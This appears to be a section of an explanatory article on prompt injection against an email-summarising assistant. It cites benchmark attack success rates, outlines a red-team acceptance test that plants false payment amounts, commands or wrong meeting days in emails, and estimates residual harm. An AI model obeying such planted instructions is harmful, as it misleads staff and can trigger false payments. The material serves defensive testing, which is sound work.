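Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which followed three weeks later, reports results similar to or better than Opus 5's on every prompt injection test. *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes progress in Claude Haiku 5.5, a small model for quick, repetitive work that a firm summarising 50,000 messages a day might well choose. Gibney's test used the older Haiku 4.5, so Haiku 5.5 may do better on the same email.

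Attack success also depends on the environment the model works in. According to VentureBeat, 200 attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment all failed. When the model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. *LivePI*, a 2026 benchmark designed to resemble real deployments, includes an example where a user asks the model to summarise an email that contains planted instructions. Across all the benchmark's channels, attacks on five recent models succeeded between 10.7% and 29.6% of the time.

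Gray Swan's benchmark counts irreversible harmful actions, such as leaking data, destroying files or making payments, but not summaries that contain a false amount. A model could therefore have an excellent score and still repeat a false figure, so the firm has to measure this itself.

### An acceptance test for the mail assistant

The firm could begin with 60 realistic emails and prepare a clean and an attacked version of each. Twenty attacks would be designed to put a false payment amount in the summary, 20 to put a command there and 20 to put a wrong meeting day. The organisers would define success before the first run. Half the attacks would use only visible text, so that the cleaner cannot remove them all.

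Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers details of every defence. The firm's testers therefore know how the cleaner and the checks work. They see each summary and have 50 attempts per email to improve the attack. The most effective version then goes to employees who have agreed to take part but don't know which messages are attacks. These employees use a copy of the assistant and a dummy payment system, and the planted command only creates a marker file.

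For each email, the organisers record how far the attack got. The limits here are illustrative:

| Stage | What the organisers count | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Text injected | The planted text reaches the model | Record only |
| Output changed | The summary or calendar entry follows the planted text | 6 of 60 |
| Check passed | The employee sees the false output without a warning | 3 of 60 |
| Harm completed | The dummy payment leaves, the command runs or the manager keeps the wrong day | 0 of 60 |

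The last two stages can change which assistant a firm should choose. Suppose one assistant produces a single false summary, and the clerk pays the false amount. Another produces six, but the quoted sentences and telephone calls stop all six from leading to a false payment. The first assistant would do better on a test that counted only false summaries, even though it was the one that led to a loss. That count still matters because it shows how much the firm depends on the later checks.

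The firm puts the clean emails through the same process to measure how often summaries contain mistakes without an attack and how many harmless messages trigger a warning. If warnings are common, employees will learn to ignore them.

With no completed harms in 60 emails, the true rate for emails of this kind could still be about 5%. To support a claim that the rate is at most 1%, the firm would need about 300 different emails without a failure. Repeating the same 60 would not be enough, because attempts at one email are not independent. The firm should repeat the test after any change to the model, its instructions or the cleaner, and include some new attacks each time.

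### When not to use a model

To apply David C's advice about risks that a system cannot tolerate, the firm has to estimate the remaining harm.

If we again assume 50 attacks a day and a 0.2% success rate, the assistant would produce about 36 false summaries a year. If employees acted on one in ten, they would take roughly four harmful actions a year. If telephone calls stopped 95% of those, about one would get through every five or six years. But the 0.2% comes from a benchmark of harmful actions, and false summaries may be easier to produce. At a success rate of 5%, the same checks would let through four or five harmful actions a year.

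The firm might accept that risk for small orders of office supplies, where it can recover the money or absorb the loss, but it should not do so for a payment large enough to threaten the business. If a use is acceptable only at the most optimistic success rate, the firm should treat it as unacceptable.

A model is the wrong tool when people will act on its summary without seeing the source, a misleading summary would cause serious harm that is hard to reverse, and no independent check is possible in time. An example is a service that summarises emergency reports and hides the originals from the staff who decide where to send help. Adding a second model would not make this safe, since the same report could mislead both.

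The decision can apply to one type of message instead of the whole service. The firm could keep summaries for routine enquiries but show only the original email whenever ordinary code finds bank details in it. The payment system would still require a call to the supplier for any new account, in case the code missed an unusual format. The clerk would spend a little longer reading each invoice.
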